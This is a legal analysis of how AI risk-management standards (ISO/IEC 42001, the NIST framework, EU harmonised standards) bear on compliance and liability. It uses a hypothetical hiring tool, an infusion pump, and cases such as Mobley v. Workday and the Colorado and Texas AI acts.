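| Instructions and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | A one-page notice for employers | Expand it into full instructions and build in the means for recruiters to oversee the tool |
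| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Error rates and nightly tests | Declare the accuracy figures and test resistance to attacks |
| Quality management (Article 17) | A certified management system | Add a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for dealing with authorities, perhaps by following EN 18286 |
| Steps before sale (Articles 43 and 47 to 49) | Nothing | Assess conformity, sign a declaration, add the CE marking and register the tool |

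The company already has much of the evidence for Articles 9 and 17. This is probably the most expensive part, because it took hundreds of hours of expert reading. The company has done much less of the legal work. The Act also requires some things that ISO/IEC 42001 left to the company's choice. For example, the standard would have allowed it not to disclose the 3-point gap between groups A and B, but Article 13 calls for instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups.

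The company would assess the tool's conformity itself, because the Act does not require an outside body for hiring systems. The Act also doesn't require the outside audit the company paid for, and that audit gives the tool no presumption of conformity.

The diploma fault shows how the duties after sale differ. The company told employers within two days that the tool had wrongly rejected 64 qualified nurses, 52 of them from group B, which satisfied its ISO incident plan. If the fault broke EU discrimination law, it would count as a serious incident under the Act, and the company would generally have to report it to a national authority within 15 days of learning about it.

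The 2026 amendments make two of these tasks easier. Providers could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The amendments extend this permission to deployers, so an employer could check its own shortlists for bias. They also let all small and medium-sized companies use simplified quality management, which the Act had reserved for the smallest firms.

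### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their standards for the Act affect who gets a job or a loan. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made the standards bodies' work open or balanced enough. The Ombudsman's opening letter sets out concerns that JTC 21 doesn't publish its minutes or the interests its members represent, and that big technology companies prevail.

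The legal argument rests on two rulings of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that if a standard is law, the public should be able to see who writes it. The Commission answers that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the rulings don't cover drafts or minutes. It adds that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

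On the balance of interests in JTC 21, the Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because the Commission holds no official figures and an "independent" could be a consultant with technology companies as clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. Attendance also takes time and money, and a trade union has less of both than a large company. The EU contributes by giving the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000 a year, which covers its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

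The Commission also argues that the work needs technical experts, many of whom are in industry, and that it checks the result before citing it. The Ombudsman largely accepted this on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and called the Commission's review meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

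The Commission's review is a safeguard, but it works better for technical questions than for value judgments. Engineers are well placed to decide how many applications a bias test needs, or whether a company may test on the data it used for training. But how large a gap in error rates between men and women is tolerable depends on how much unfairness a society will accept in exchange for quicker hiring. If a standard sets a limit, a private committee has made that choice for everyone; otherwise each provider makes it for its own product, as under ISO/IEC 42001.

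Legislators or courts should set that limit, and the standard should specify how to measure the gap. Until then, JTC 21 could at least publish its members' employers and clients, so that applicants can see whether the people who wrote the bias test work for companies that sell hiring tools.

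## What does conformance count for in a lawsuit?

Where no statute makes conformance a defence, following ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework is only evidence that a provider took care. A court can accept that evidence and still hold the provider liable. The evidence helps most against a negligence claim, which is about the provider's conduct, and less against a claim about a defective product or unequal results. In the United States, most of this law comes from state courts, so the details vary by state.

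### Negligence and the standard of care

To win a negligence claim, an injured person generally has to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused harm that the law compensates. The standard of care is how careful a reasonable person or firm would be in the same position.

The hiring tool is a poor fit for negligence because a rejected applicant usually loses only money, and courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no contract with the defendant. The infusion pump is a clearer case. Suppose its AI software is meant to stop the flow when a dose runs too high, but misses one overdose in every 100,000 infusions. Each missed overdose causes $2 million of harm on average. A second, independent check would catch nearly all of these missed overdoses and cost $6 per infusion.

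The American judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For the pump, P × L is $2 million divided by 100,000, or $20 per infusion. Because $6 is less than $20, the maker should have added the check. Juries seldom see figures this precise, and any they do see may well come from the maker's own risk assessment.

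### Why following the industry does not settle the matter

The pump maker might answer that none of its competitors has a second check either. Hand also decided the leading case on this argument, the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio, because the owner supplied none and the masters' own sets were broken. Four other tows took shelter, partly because of the forecast. The two tugs kept going, and each lost a barge in a gale.

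Only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner, who had not, was arguably following common practice. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required". The court held the tugs liable.

Hand found no settled custom about radios, so he didn't have to condemn a universal practice. Only some tugs had them, and he concluded that the owners who thought radios necessary were right. AI providers are in much the same position today. If three of ten pump makers had a second check, a court could decide that those three were right and the other seven were too slow to add one.

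The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, also treats compliance with custom as evidence of care that does not rule out a finding of negligence (section 13, quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*). Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, notes that "custom" here includes the standards of private organisations and the recommendations of government agencies, which would cover both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is likewise evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive".

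Falling short of a standard tends to hurt a defendant more than meeting it helps. Kritchevsky recounts the law professor Clarence Morris's 1942 explanation. If a company followed common practice, the jury still has to ask whether something safer was practical. If it did less, other companies have already shown that the safer method was practical and that the company could have learned about it. Even then, the jury doesn't have to find negligence, and the shortfall counts only if it increased the risk. A pump maker that skipped a management review, for example, could argue that the review would never have dealt with overdoses.

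A certificate would therefore give the pump maker limited help. The jury has to decide whether the maker should have added one particular check. The certificate supports the claim that the company is generally careful, but it could still have been careless about one feature. The patient's lawyer could also use the standard to look for failures. If the company released an update without repeating its risk assessment, the lawyer could cite clause 8.2 and ask why other companies manage to follow it.

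A certificate would help a defendant much more if courts judged AI engineers the way they judge doctors. In medical cases, professional custom sets the standard of care, so a doctor who did what competent colleagues do has usually met it.

### Voluntary standards and binding rules

Kritchevsky uses a hotel swimming pool to illustrate the difference between a voluntary standard and a law. If a child drowns in an unfenced pool and a local law required a fence, the hotel is generally negligent "per se", meaning that breaking the law is itself negligence. The jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether this caused the death. If only a private safety guideline called for a fence, the jury weighs the guideline with the other evidence and can find that the hotel acted reasonably.

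| | Voluntary standard | Binding safety law |
|---|---|---|
| The provider complied | Evidence of care, not conclusive | Evidence of care, not conclusive |
| The provider fell short | Evidence of negligence, often with considerable weight | Negligence in itself in most US states, unless the provider has an excuse |

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), breaking a law is negligence in itself only if the law aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. One recognised excuse is having taken reasonable care in trying to comply. A provider with a good management system might be able to use its records to show that care.

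Courts treat a voluntary standard as law once a legislature has adopted it. If a state required hospitals' suppliers to follow ISO/IEC 42001, skipping a risk assessment could be negligence in itself, provided that the court saw the requirement as a safety rule and the omission caused the injury.

Kritchevsky doubts that this difference between law and custom makes sense. The experts who write safety standards may know more than the legislators who pass statutes, and both kinds of rule can be out of date. She would treat breaking a law as only evidence of negligence too, unless the legislature clearly intended more. Her criticism of how old statutes are treated is fair, but a legislature is at least accountable to the public, so courts have some reason to be wary of letting a private committee's standard bind a jury.

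### When the claim is about the product

Product liability depends mainly on the pump itself, not on how its maker is organised. US law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. If one pump leaves the factory with a cracked sensor, the maker is strictly liable, meaning it has to pay even if it took every possible precaution. For a design defect, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

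Suppose two companies sell identical pumps that lack a second check. One company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and thorough records, and the other has neither. If the missing check is a design defect, the certified company's pump is defective too.

States disagree on whether a jury should hear that a product met industry standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a case about a scaffold, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a decision to keep such evidence out of a strict liability trial. New Mexico has a jury instruction for strict liability comparable to the one for negligence. Compliance with binding regulations doesn't settle these cases either. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* reports that critics wanted courts to give compliance more weight, but that the drafters of the Restatement on product liability largely kept the traditional approach.

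The maker's process can still matter indirectly. If the company tested a second check and found that it wrongly stopped one infusion in 50, the test report is good evidence that the alternative design was worse. An engineer who gave the same opinion after the lawsuit began, without documentation, would be much less persuasive.

### Discrimination claims based on effects

Good process is also a weak answer to a claim of "disparate impact", which challenges a practice for its unequal effects, because applicants don't have to show that the employer was careless. Under Title VII, they first show that a particular practice causes a disparity by race, sex or another protected characteristic. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful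 practice with a smaller disparity. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held that good intent does not save a practice that has unequal effects and isn't related to the job.

The retrained hiring tool advances about 32% of group A and 28% of group B, which we assume is a protected group. These rates pass the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would very rarely produce a 4-point gap among 10,000 applicants. Rejected applicants could therefore still argue that the tool has an unlawful effect, and a complete set of ISO records would not reduce the gap.

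The contents of the records could matter a great deal, though. The panel's study of who was qualified might help show that the scores are related to the job. The retraining results would show that the provider looked for a fairer version. But the records would help the applicants if they also showed that another round of retraining would have halved the gap at little cost, and that the employer knew this and declined the update.

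A provider's risk management process matters more when applicants claim that a company discriminated on purpose. It would be hard to argue that a provider wanted a gap in outcomes between groups if it had measured the gap, spent money on reducing it and told employers how much remained.

### The risk register as evidence

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework both call for records that lawyers on either side of a lawsuit would want. In US litigation, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other. A risk register written as an ordinary business record is unlikely to be protected from disclosure just because a lawyer received a copy.

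Here is how two lawyers might read the records on group B:

| What the records show | The provider's lawyer | The applicants' lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly rejected 35% of qualified people in group B | The company looked for the problem before anyone complained | The company knew |
| Retraining reduced this to 23% | It spent money and fixed most of it | It released the tool with the rest |
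| The company replaced its limit of 2 errors in 100 | The old limit was unrealistic, since recruiters make more errors than the tool | The tool failed the test, so the company changed the test |
| The chief executive accepted the residual risk | A senior person took responsibility | A senior person knowingly accepted harm to other people |

Such evidence hurt Ford in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about a Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. There was evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel system's weakness and that managers knew of inexpensive fixes. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

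Choosing not to measure a product's dangers is mostly a poor way to avoid liability for negligence, because negligence depends on what the company should have known as well as what it knew. A pump maker that never measured how many overdoses its pump missed would have to explain why. But punitive damages usually require something like conscious disregard of a danger, so a company with no records may well be better off on that question than one that measured the danger and ignored it. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework can remove this incentive to stay ignorant.

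The best protection is to act on what the records show and to write down the reason for each decision. The entry "Second check rejected: $6 per infusion" would look terrible to a jury next to an expected harm of $20. A better reason, if true, would be that the check wrongly stopped one infusion in 50 and that interruptions harmed more patients than overdoses did. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy advises companies that deploy autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

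US evidence law gives some protection to companies that fix a fault after an accident. If the maker adds a second check after a patient is injured, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the patient from using that change to prove that the maker was negligent or the pump defective. The patient can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the check was feasible if the maker denies this. Many courts also admit the company's own investigation into the cause, which they treat as separate from the repair. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires records of both the investigation and the repair.

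### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched US case on AI in hiring involves software much like the hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and received only rejections, some allegedly within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of discriminatory effects to proceed, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), which relays reporting by Reuters in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

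Workday argued that it isn't an employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an "employment agency", but found it plausible that Workday acted as its customers' "agent", because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If that theory succeeds at trial, a provider could be directly liable for discrimination even though its customers do the hiring.

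In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. More than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination act does not let job applicants sue over discriminatory effects, and HR Dive reports that the company relied on decisions by two appeals courts. In June, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to dismiss the claims.

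The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order is directed at federal agencies, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can still pursue disparate-impact claims.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their claims as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and says that each customer chooses which features to switch on. It also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs report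 the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison of rejections from both kinds of employer doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's chances, because most applications fail with or without it. To find out, someone would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the case does not include it. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

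Workday does point to its process in public. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports a spokesperson's statement that the company rigorously tests its products under a "Responsible AI program" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Workday also announced in 2025 that outside firms had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001 and attested to its use of the NIST framework. But Bot Mutiny reports arguments about who controlled the decisions and whom the software scored.

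Event logs could settle the second question, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets the provider decide what they record. A provider with detailed logs could prove that its tool never scored a particular applicant, or the logs could supply the evidence that applicant lacks. A provider that recorded very little could argue, as Workday does, that the applicants have no proof. US courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but usually not for failing to record something.

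### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The main early US case on product liability for a chatbot ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that the service was not a product.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against Character Technologies and Google proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, and other courts don't have to follow it.

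The distinction between the app and the words it produces would matter to many providers. If an infusion pump's software miscalculates a dose, the fault is fairly clearly in the product. If a medical chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose, the provider can argue that the claim is about information rather than a product. A certificate would not help with either argument, because neither is about how carefully the provider worked.

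### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), lists software as a product, and its preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers. Information itself, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can bring one under the new rules.

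Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition.

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the product's foreseeable use and whether it keeps learning after sale. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the pump maker could not avoid liability by telling nurses that the software sometimes misses an overdose. It also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract.

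An injured patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The maker may also have to compile new documents from information it already holds. A risk register is an obvious document to request. Reed Smith warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states, so sending the register through the legal department may not keep it out of court.

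The court must also presume some facts, unless the maker proves otherwise:

| If | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
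| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these could matter most for AI, because the patient would not have to explain how the pump's software works or why its complexity makes the case hard to prove. The presumption about mandatory rules also covers products that lack the logging the law requires, so a maker could be worse off without records.

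ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so breaking it does not trigger the presumption about mandatory rules. Following it does not provide a defence either, because the directive's compliance defence covers only legal requirements. That defence is also very narrow. It exempts a maker only if complying with those requirements made the product defective. Suppose a regulation required every pump to restart automatically after a power cut, and the restart caused an overdose. The maker could use the defence if the law had left it no safer way to comply, but not merely because the pump had met every rule.

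Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it isn't enough that the maker followed a good process and found nothing. The defence could fail if the maker's own register shows that an engineer had found the defect. Some countries restrict the defence, and Finland does not allow it.

### The gap left by the AI Liability Directive

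The new directive would do little for people the hiring tool rejects. It provides compensation for death, personal injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not for discrimination or financial loss alone. A man whose fortieth automatic rejection led to medically recognised depression might have a claim for psychological injury. He would still have to show that the tool was unsafe in the directive's sense and caused his illness, which would be difficult.

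In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, including those for discrimination. It would have let courts order providers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a provider's breach of duty caused the AI's output. A rejected applicant could have obtained a provider's risk records much more easily. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

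Rejected applicants in the EU therefore depend on equality law, data protection law and each country's rules on fault. Equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, but those facts are hard to find. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. Given that limit, an applicant is unlikely to see the provider's risk register before suing.

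## Which laws have made conformance a defence?

Few laws make conformance a defence, and those that do protect companies less than summaries of them suggest. Several US states protect companies that follow recognised cybersecurity frameworks. Colorado passed a similar law for AI in 2024, naming both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, but repealed its protections before they took effect. A Texas law now in force names a NIST document, but following that document helps a company only if the company finds its own violation.

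### Presumptions, defences and the right to cure

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care means a court treats the company as careful until the other side proves otherwise. The company usually has to show first that it met the conditions for the presumption, such as giving customers the required documents. The presumption can add less than it seems to, because someone who alleges carelessness generally has to prove it anyway. It mainly requires the other side to have evidence of a specific failure.

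An affirmative defence lets a company escape liability even if the other side has proved its case, but the company must prove every part of the defence. If the evidence on whether the company followed a framework is evenly balanced, the defence fails.

A right to cure gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can sue, so nobody has to prove anything in court unless the company misses the deadline. A company can fix a missing notice by sending it late, but a late fix does little for a nurse who missed an interview in March if the hospital has hired someone else by May.

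### The cybersecurity laws that came first

Ohio passed the first of the cybersecurity laws in 2018. Its Data Protection Act gives a company an affirmative defence against lawsuits that blame a data breach on its poor security. The company must have a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security. The programme has to suit the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. When the framework changes, the company generally has a year to conform to the new version. The company doesn't need a certificate, although one would be useful evidence.

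The Ohio defence covers only tort claims, such as negligence. A customer whose contract promised secure storage can still sue for breach of that promise.

Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021 and Iowa did so in 2023. Utah withholds it from a company that knew of a threat, did not act in a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's 2021 law protects a conforming company only from punitive damages, and not if it was grossly negligent. Texas passed a law like Connecticut's in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Suppose a breach costs customers $300,000 and a jury would add $500,000 in punitive damages. On a negligence claim, a conforming company would owe nothing in Ohio and $300,000 in Connecticut.

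There is little evidence that these laws have changed anything. Courts seem to have decided few, if any, published cases on the basis of the Ohio defence, and no study appears to have measured whether breaches became rarer in the states that adopted such a defence. Many data breach cases settle, or fail because customers can't show that they lost anything, before a court considers the defence. A company that relies on it also has to disclose its security records to the other side.

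### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required providers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Two of its provisions named the frameworks but differed in an important word.

The first provision, section 6-1-1703(2), would have required deployers, such as an employer using the hiring tool, to have a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The attorney general could also designate other frameworks. Having this programme was one of the duties an employer had to meet to get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Providers could get the same presumption without following a framework, but it depended on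 disclosures to customers, the public and the attorney general.

The second provision, section 6-1-1706(3), was an affirmative defence for both providers and deployers. It had two parts, and the company had to prove both:

- **Discovery and cure.** The company found and fixed the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
- **Compliance with frameworks.** The company was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. It could instead use another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

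Because of that "and", an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would not have been enough. A company with only the certificate could have argued that ISO/IEC 42001 counted as "another" framework, but the list had just named the standard, so this is an awkward reading. The company would also have had to show that the standard was as strict as the act, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require employers to explain adverse decisions to the people affected, as the act did.

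Proving compliance with the NIST framework would have been even harder, because the framework sets no threshold for compliance. The defence also referred to the latest version of the framework, so NIST's revision could have changed what a company had to prove.

If the attorney general had accused the software company of carelessness over group B, the company could have shown that it found the gap in its own tests and cut it from 15 percentage points to 3. The attorney general might have replied that this reduction was not a cure, and the company would have had the burden of proving that it was.

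Even a complete defence would have been narrow. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and section 6-1-1706(5) limited the presumption and the defence to actions brought by the attorney general. Neither would have applied if a rejected applicant had sued under Title VII or Colorado's existing discrimination law.

The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026. The legislature postponed them to 30 June, then replaced the act before that date. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), a director at the privacy association IAPP, calls the act "never implemented" in *A view from DC*.

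### What replaced it in Colorado

The replacement, SB 26-189, went from introduction to the governor's signature in two weeks, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The final Senate vote was 34 to 1. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

The new act does not mention NIST or ISO/IEC 42001, so news reports that the NIST defence survives are wrong. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the provisions the legislature left out include mandatory risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Without that duty, the presumption of care had no purpose.

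The act's remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. A provider must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data used to train it. An employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Most of the act does not apply to medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration, so it would do little to regulate the infusion pump.

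**The right to cure.** If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the company gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. The attorney general doesn't have to offer this to a company that broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. The right expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many companies received a cure period and how many missed the deadline. This kind of evidence is missing for the cybersecurity laws.

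When someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws over a decision an AI tool influenced, the court divides fault between the tool's provider and the employer. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the provider 60% at fault for poor testing and the employer 40% at fault for ignoring a warning. The provider owes $60,000. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant can't collect the other $40,000 from the provider unless existing law allows it.

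A provider is liable under this rule only if the employer used the tool in a way the provider intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. In its notice, the software company tells employers not to use the scores to choose people for redundancy. If an employer does so anyway, the company has a good answer to a claim, unless its own sales staff advertised the tool for redundancies. Good documentation therefore has some legal value in Colorado, but the provider's protection depends on how the employer used the tool, not on whether the provider conformed to a standard.

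The act voids contract clauses that make an employer pay for discrimination awards against a provider when the awards result from the provider's own acts or omissions. It also protects providers from similar clauses written by employers. There is an exception for providers that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. Both sides can still buy insurance.

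Under section 6-1-1709(2) of the Colorado act, complying with the act "does not constitute a defense" to breaking any other law. The Colorado General Assembly put this rule in the act twice. For example, an employer that sends every notice on time can still lose a discrimination case.

### The attorney general's rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and on applicants' rights by 1 January 2027. The first draft is dated 11 August 2026, according to the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October, but the attorney general does not appear to have published the final rules by early December.

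The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), repeated that compliance does not ensure compliance with other statutes. It also proposed requiring employers to disclose a score, and the personal data behind it, if the score was a principal reason for rejecting an applicant. If the final rules keep this requirement, a rejected applicant in Colorado would start a lawsuit with evidence that most applicants elsewhere never see.

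Businesses want more time to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for duties under the rules to start at least 12 months after the final text. The attorney general has only promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw is right that this promise doesn't bind anyone. If the delay isn't possible, the Chamber wants the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones. That would be more lenient than the statute, under which a single knowing violation is enough to lose the right to cure. Technology and banking groups also complained about the timing at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

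The act sets the January start date in one section and the deadline for the attorney general's rules in others, and it does not make the start conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules. Davis Polk describes it as conditional, but a company that waits for the rules is taking a risk.

According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and enforcement was suspended as of October. Colorado has since replaced that act, and the new one was not yet in force in October. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the new act's start date. Companies should plan for that date unless a court order expressly covers the new act.

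### What the Texas act protects

The Texas act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and, among other things, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The wording of section 552.105(e) suggests that complying with a NIST framework gives narrower protection than some law firms say. They describe it as a defence in its own right.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant can't be found liable if it discovers a violation through "an internal review process" and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk management framework. It is also protected, without meeting that condition, if it discovers the violation through feedback from someone who believes there has been one, through testing (including adversarial testing), or by following state agencies' guidelines.

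The fourth route is easy to misread because the condition about NIST comes first and the words "an internal review process" come at the very end. A reader who stops early sees a defence for anyone who complies with NIST. But the whole list depends on the verb "discovers", and if compliance were enough by itself, the last four words would have no function. Read this way, the results are:

| What happened | Protected by these four routes? |
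|---|---|
| The company follows NIST, and an internal review finds the violation | Yes |
| The company follows no framework, and an internal review finds the violation | No |
| The company follows no framework, but a test finds the violation | Yes |
| The company follows NIST but never discovers the violation | No |

A company in the last row could argue that the legislature meant to reward good risk management generally. It could also argue that the attorney general's notice was "feedback" through which it discovered the violation. A court would probably resist the second argument, because accepting it would protect almost everyone who received a notice.

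Following a framework adds little to a company's defence if the company can rely on testing instead. Suppose an engineer secretly sets the hiring tool to mark down applicants over 55, and a colleague finds the setting while reading the code. That seems to count as internal review, so the company needs to have followed a framework to use the defence. It wouldn't need to have followed one if the colleague had found the setting by running two sets of test CVs through the tool.

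If a company does need a framework, the Generative AI Profile is a poor fit for the hiring tool, which mainly scores people and does not generate content. The main NIST framework would probably qualify as "another" recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 probably would too, although a lawyer could object that it is a management system standard. "Substantially complies" is also less strict than the wording in Colorado's 2024 act, which required compliance with both documents.

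Colorado's 2024 defence required a company to discover and cure the violation, but the Texas defence, in section 552.105(e), mentions only discovery. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation in testing and did nothing about it. A separate section gives every company 60 days to cure a violation after written notice from the attorney general. A company that cures in time, documents the fix and changes its policies as needed can't be sued under the act. The four routes therefore matter mainly to companies that did not or could not cure, and a court may be reluctant to excuse a company that knowingly left a violation in place.

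The act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, even one that follows no framework. This presumption probably matters little, because the main prohibitions for private companies concern what they intended rather than how careful they were. An unequal effect alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Nobody intended the original gap between groups A and B, so it probably would not break the Texas act.

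All these protections apply to the attorney general's actions under the act. Penalties in those actions range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be cured, with more for each day a violation continues. The act creates no private right to sue. It also doesn't extend the defence to lawsuits under other laws, so a provider that fully follows the NIST framework could defeat the Texas attorney general's action and still lose a Title VII, negligence or product liability suit.

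### California's approach

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, deal more with who checks AI than with which framework a company follows. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, offered a liability shield. State-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and certification would have helped the developer in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. This went much further than Colorado's or Texas's protection because it covered private claims. Many descriptions of the bill date from the early drafts, so a developer would need to check that the enacted law contains such a clause before relying on it.

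AB 1405 began as a bill to require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Such rules could make an audit more credible as evidence in court, but they would not make the audit a defence.

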